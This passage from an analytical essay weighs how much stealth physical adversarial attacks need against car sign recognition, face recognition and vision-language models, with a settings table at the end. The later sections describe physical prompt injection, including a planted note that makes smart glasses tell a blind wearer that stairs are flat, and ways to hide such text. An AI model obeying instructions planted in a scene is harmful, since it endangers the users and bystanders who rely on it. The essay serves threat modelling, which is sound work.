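P(sign stays hidden) = qⁿ

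P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a recognition system remembers every sign it detects, a hiding attack must work at every moment, while a fake sign needs to work only once. Over ten independent moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds 35% of the time, while a fake sign with a 10% chance at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. The gap may be smaller in practice because successive views of a sign look alike, so the moments aren't independent. Under measures that account for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeed at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knows everything about the model.

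Visible stickers already work against some cars, but in most of these tests the car still read the sign correctly. A subtler design would not have helped, and it might have made the attack less effective by restricting the pattern. The tests measured only whether the cars registered the signs, so they don't show how drivers would react to the stickers.

Fake signs are a bigger worry. In UC Irvine's announcement, Ningfei Wang, who led the study, says that spoofing a stop sign was "much easier than we expected", which fits DiffSign's success against two commercial cars. Stealth also matters less because the car keeps a detected sign in memory after the pattern is gone, so the pattern has to work only once and can be there briefly.

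Even a disguise like the camellia on the pedestrians' T-shirts may be unnecessary. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling shirts with speed limit signs. People who see a stop sign on a shirt will probably take it for a joke, and two pedestrians keeping pace with a car might look odder than their shirts.

### A security checkpoint

All four premises can easily hold at a guarded gate. The guard sees everyone who comes through, is paid to notice odd things, expects people to try to cheat, and can stop them on the spot, so attackers there need to look unsuspicious.

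What an attacker must do to go unnoticed depends on whether they want to avoid a match or get one. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of banned people trying to get any one member past cameras and guards. The guards don't know all the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible. A disguise only has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't have to look like the wearer's own face, so an image-similarity score between the disguised and undisguised faces wouldn't measure anything that matters to the guards.

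Impersonating someone is harder if a guard looks at the screen. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let three wearers avoid being correctly identified at least 80% of the time. Another design made the system identify a white man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time. A guard who compared her photograph with the man at the gate would catch him, even if his glasses looked ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both the software and the guard.

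A wearer who is recognised as someone else also has a weaker excuse than one who isn't recognised at all. Software often fails to recognise people, so a failure has an innocent explanation. The software is much less likely to mistake the wearer for a particular person with access to the building, especially twice.

If nobody is at the gate, these difficulties mostly disappear. The same is true of a stolen phone or laptop, because the thief can hold any object in front of the camera and try again in private.

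### Avoiding surveillance

Someone who wants to stay out of a face recognition database may not mind being stared at. Other people in a shop see the strange makeup or patterned jumper, but they don't know the wearer's name and have no reason to intervene. The wearer fears an automatic match, and other people's curiosity doesn't cause one. Sharif and colleagues mention makeup and hairstyles that the artist Harvey designed to defeat a common face detector. They say the results were conspicuous, which wouldn't matter to a wearer who is happy to explain them.

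Going unnoticed does matter if people are watching the cameras. Raff and colleagues point out that an operator who sees an obvious sticker on a hat can tell that the wearer is trying to hide their identity, and may scrutinize them more than someone with an uncovered face. The operator could also crop out the sticker and run the search again. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about the eye-catching clothes that hide people from detectors. Such clothes can prevent an automatic alert, but they make the wearer very easy to follow by eye from one camera to the next.

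An attack on a car is over once the car has crashed, but people can later review footage of someone wearing an adversarial artifact, or search it again with better software. To keep protecting the wearer, the artifact has to work on models that didn't exist when the footage was recorded. Neither a natural nor a conspicuous appearance helps with that.

The wearer's choice depends on whether people or software are more likely to be looking. A shopper who expects to be seen only by software can wear almost anything, while someone an operator is actively searching for would do better in plain clothes and an ordinary hat. Deniability is useful in cases between these, such as when a shop assistant asks about the glasses.

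### Text aimed at a vision-language model

Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in words. Companies are building them into robots and smart glasses. These models can read signs, and they sometimes follow written instructions in a scene as though they came from the user. Researchers call placing such instructions in a physical scene a physical prompt injection.

Ling, Hu and colleagues tested a text-based attack on ten models in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026). The attack succeeded in 70–98% of cases in simulation, and in over 80% when a small camera-carrying vehicle encountered the printed text. The attacker doesn't need to access the model or know what the user will ask. The team chose the wording offline because repeatedly testing the real system might raise suspicion.

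Ling and colleagues require that the object carrying the text look natural and suit its surroundings, such as an ordinary paper sign, a poster or a plastic bag. The wording can still reveal the attack, because anyone who can read a prompt injection can learn what it is supposed to do, whereas nobody can tell what a swirling patch is for by looking at it. A poster that looks normal from across a shopping mall may therefore look very strange from two metres away, where people can read it.

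*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) studied attacks on smart glasses, using 12 models and photographs from over 200 real places. Attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and up to 60% in the real world. In one scenario, a visually impaired wearer asks whether it is safe to walk ahead, and a note near some stairs gets the model to say that the path is flat. The wearer has the most reason to intervene but can't see the note. Sighted passers-by can see it, but they may not know that the glasses are reading it, and the wearer could reach the stairs before anyone works it out.

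In the office scenario, a written instruction makes the glasses refuse to summarise a slide during a meeting. The wearer notices the refusal at once and can read the slide, so the refusal reveals the attack even if the text is well hidden. Hiding the text helps the attacker only when the model's answer is believable and the user can't easily check it.

Li and colleagues also tested two forms of text that users are less likely to catch. Text in a foreign language is visible and may look like any other sign, but it seems harmless only to people who can't read it, and in a busy station somebody usually can. Faint fluorescent text is hard to notice in any language, and the attacker can control when it appears, so it has the same advantage as a brief projection.

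### The stealth each setting calls for

None of these settings requires an imperceptible artifact. Several require one that looks natural or unsuspicious, but only to particular people.

| Setting | Who could stop it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, driver supervising the car | The driver | Unsuspicious: nothing that makes the driver doubt the car |
| Stop sign, driverless car | Passers-by and road crews | Inconspicuous or natural-looking if it stays up; very little if it lasts seconds |
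| Guarded checkpoint | The guard | Unsuspicious and easy to explain; to pass as someone else, a real resemblance |
| Unattended gate or stolen phone | Nobody | No stealth |
| Avoiding automatic face matching | Staff, occasionally | At most a good excuse |
| Avoiding a human camera operator | The operator | Inconspicuous, on camera as well as in person |
| Text aimed at a sighted user's device | The user | Text the user misses or can't read, and a believable answer |
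| Text aimed at a robot or a blind user's glasses | Bystanders | A natural-looking sign whose wording few people will stop to read |

The same artifact can belong in more than one row. Driverless taxis, supervised cars and the road crew all encounter stickers on a real stop sign, so an attacker who wants the stickers to last has to plan for whichever of these observers is hardest to fool.
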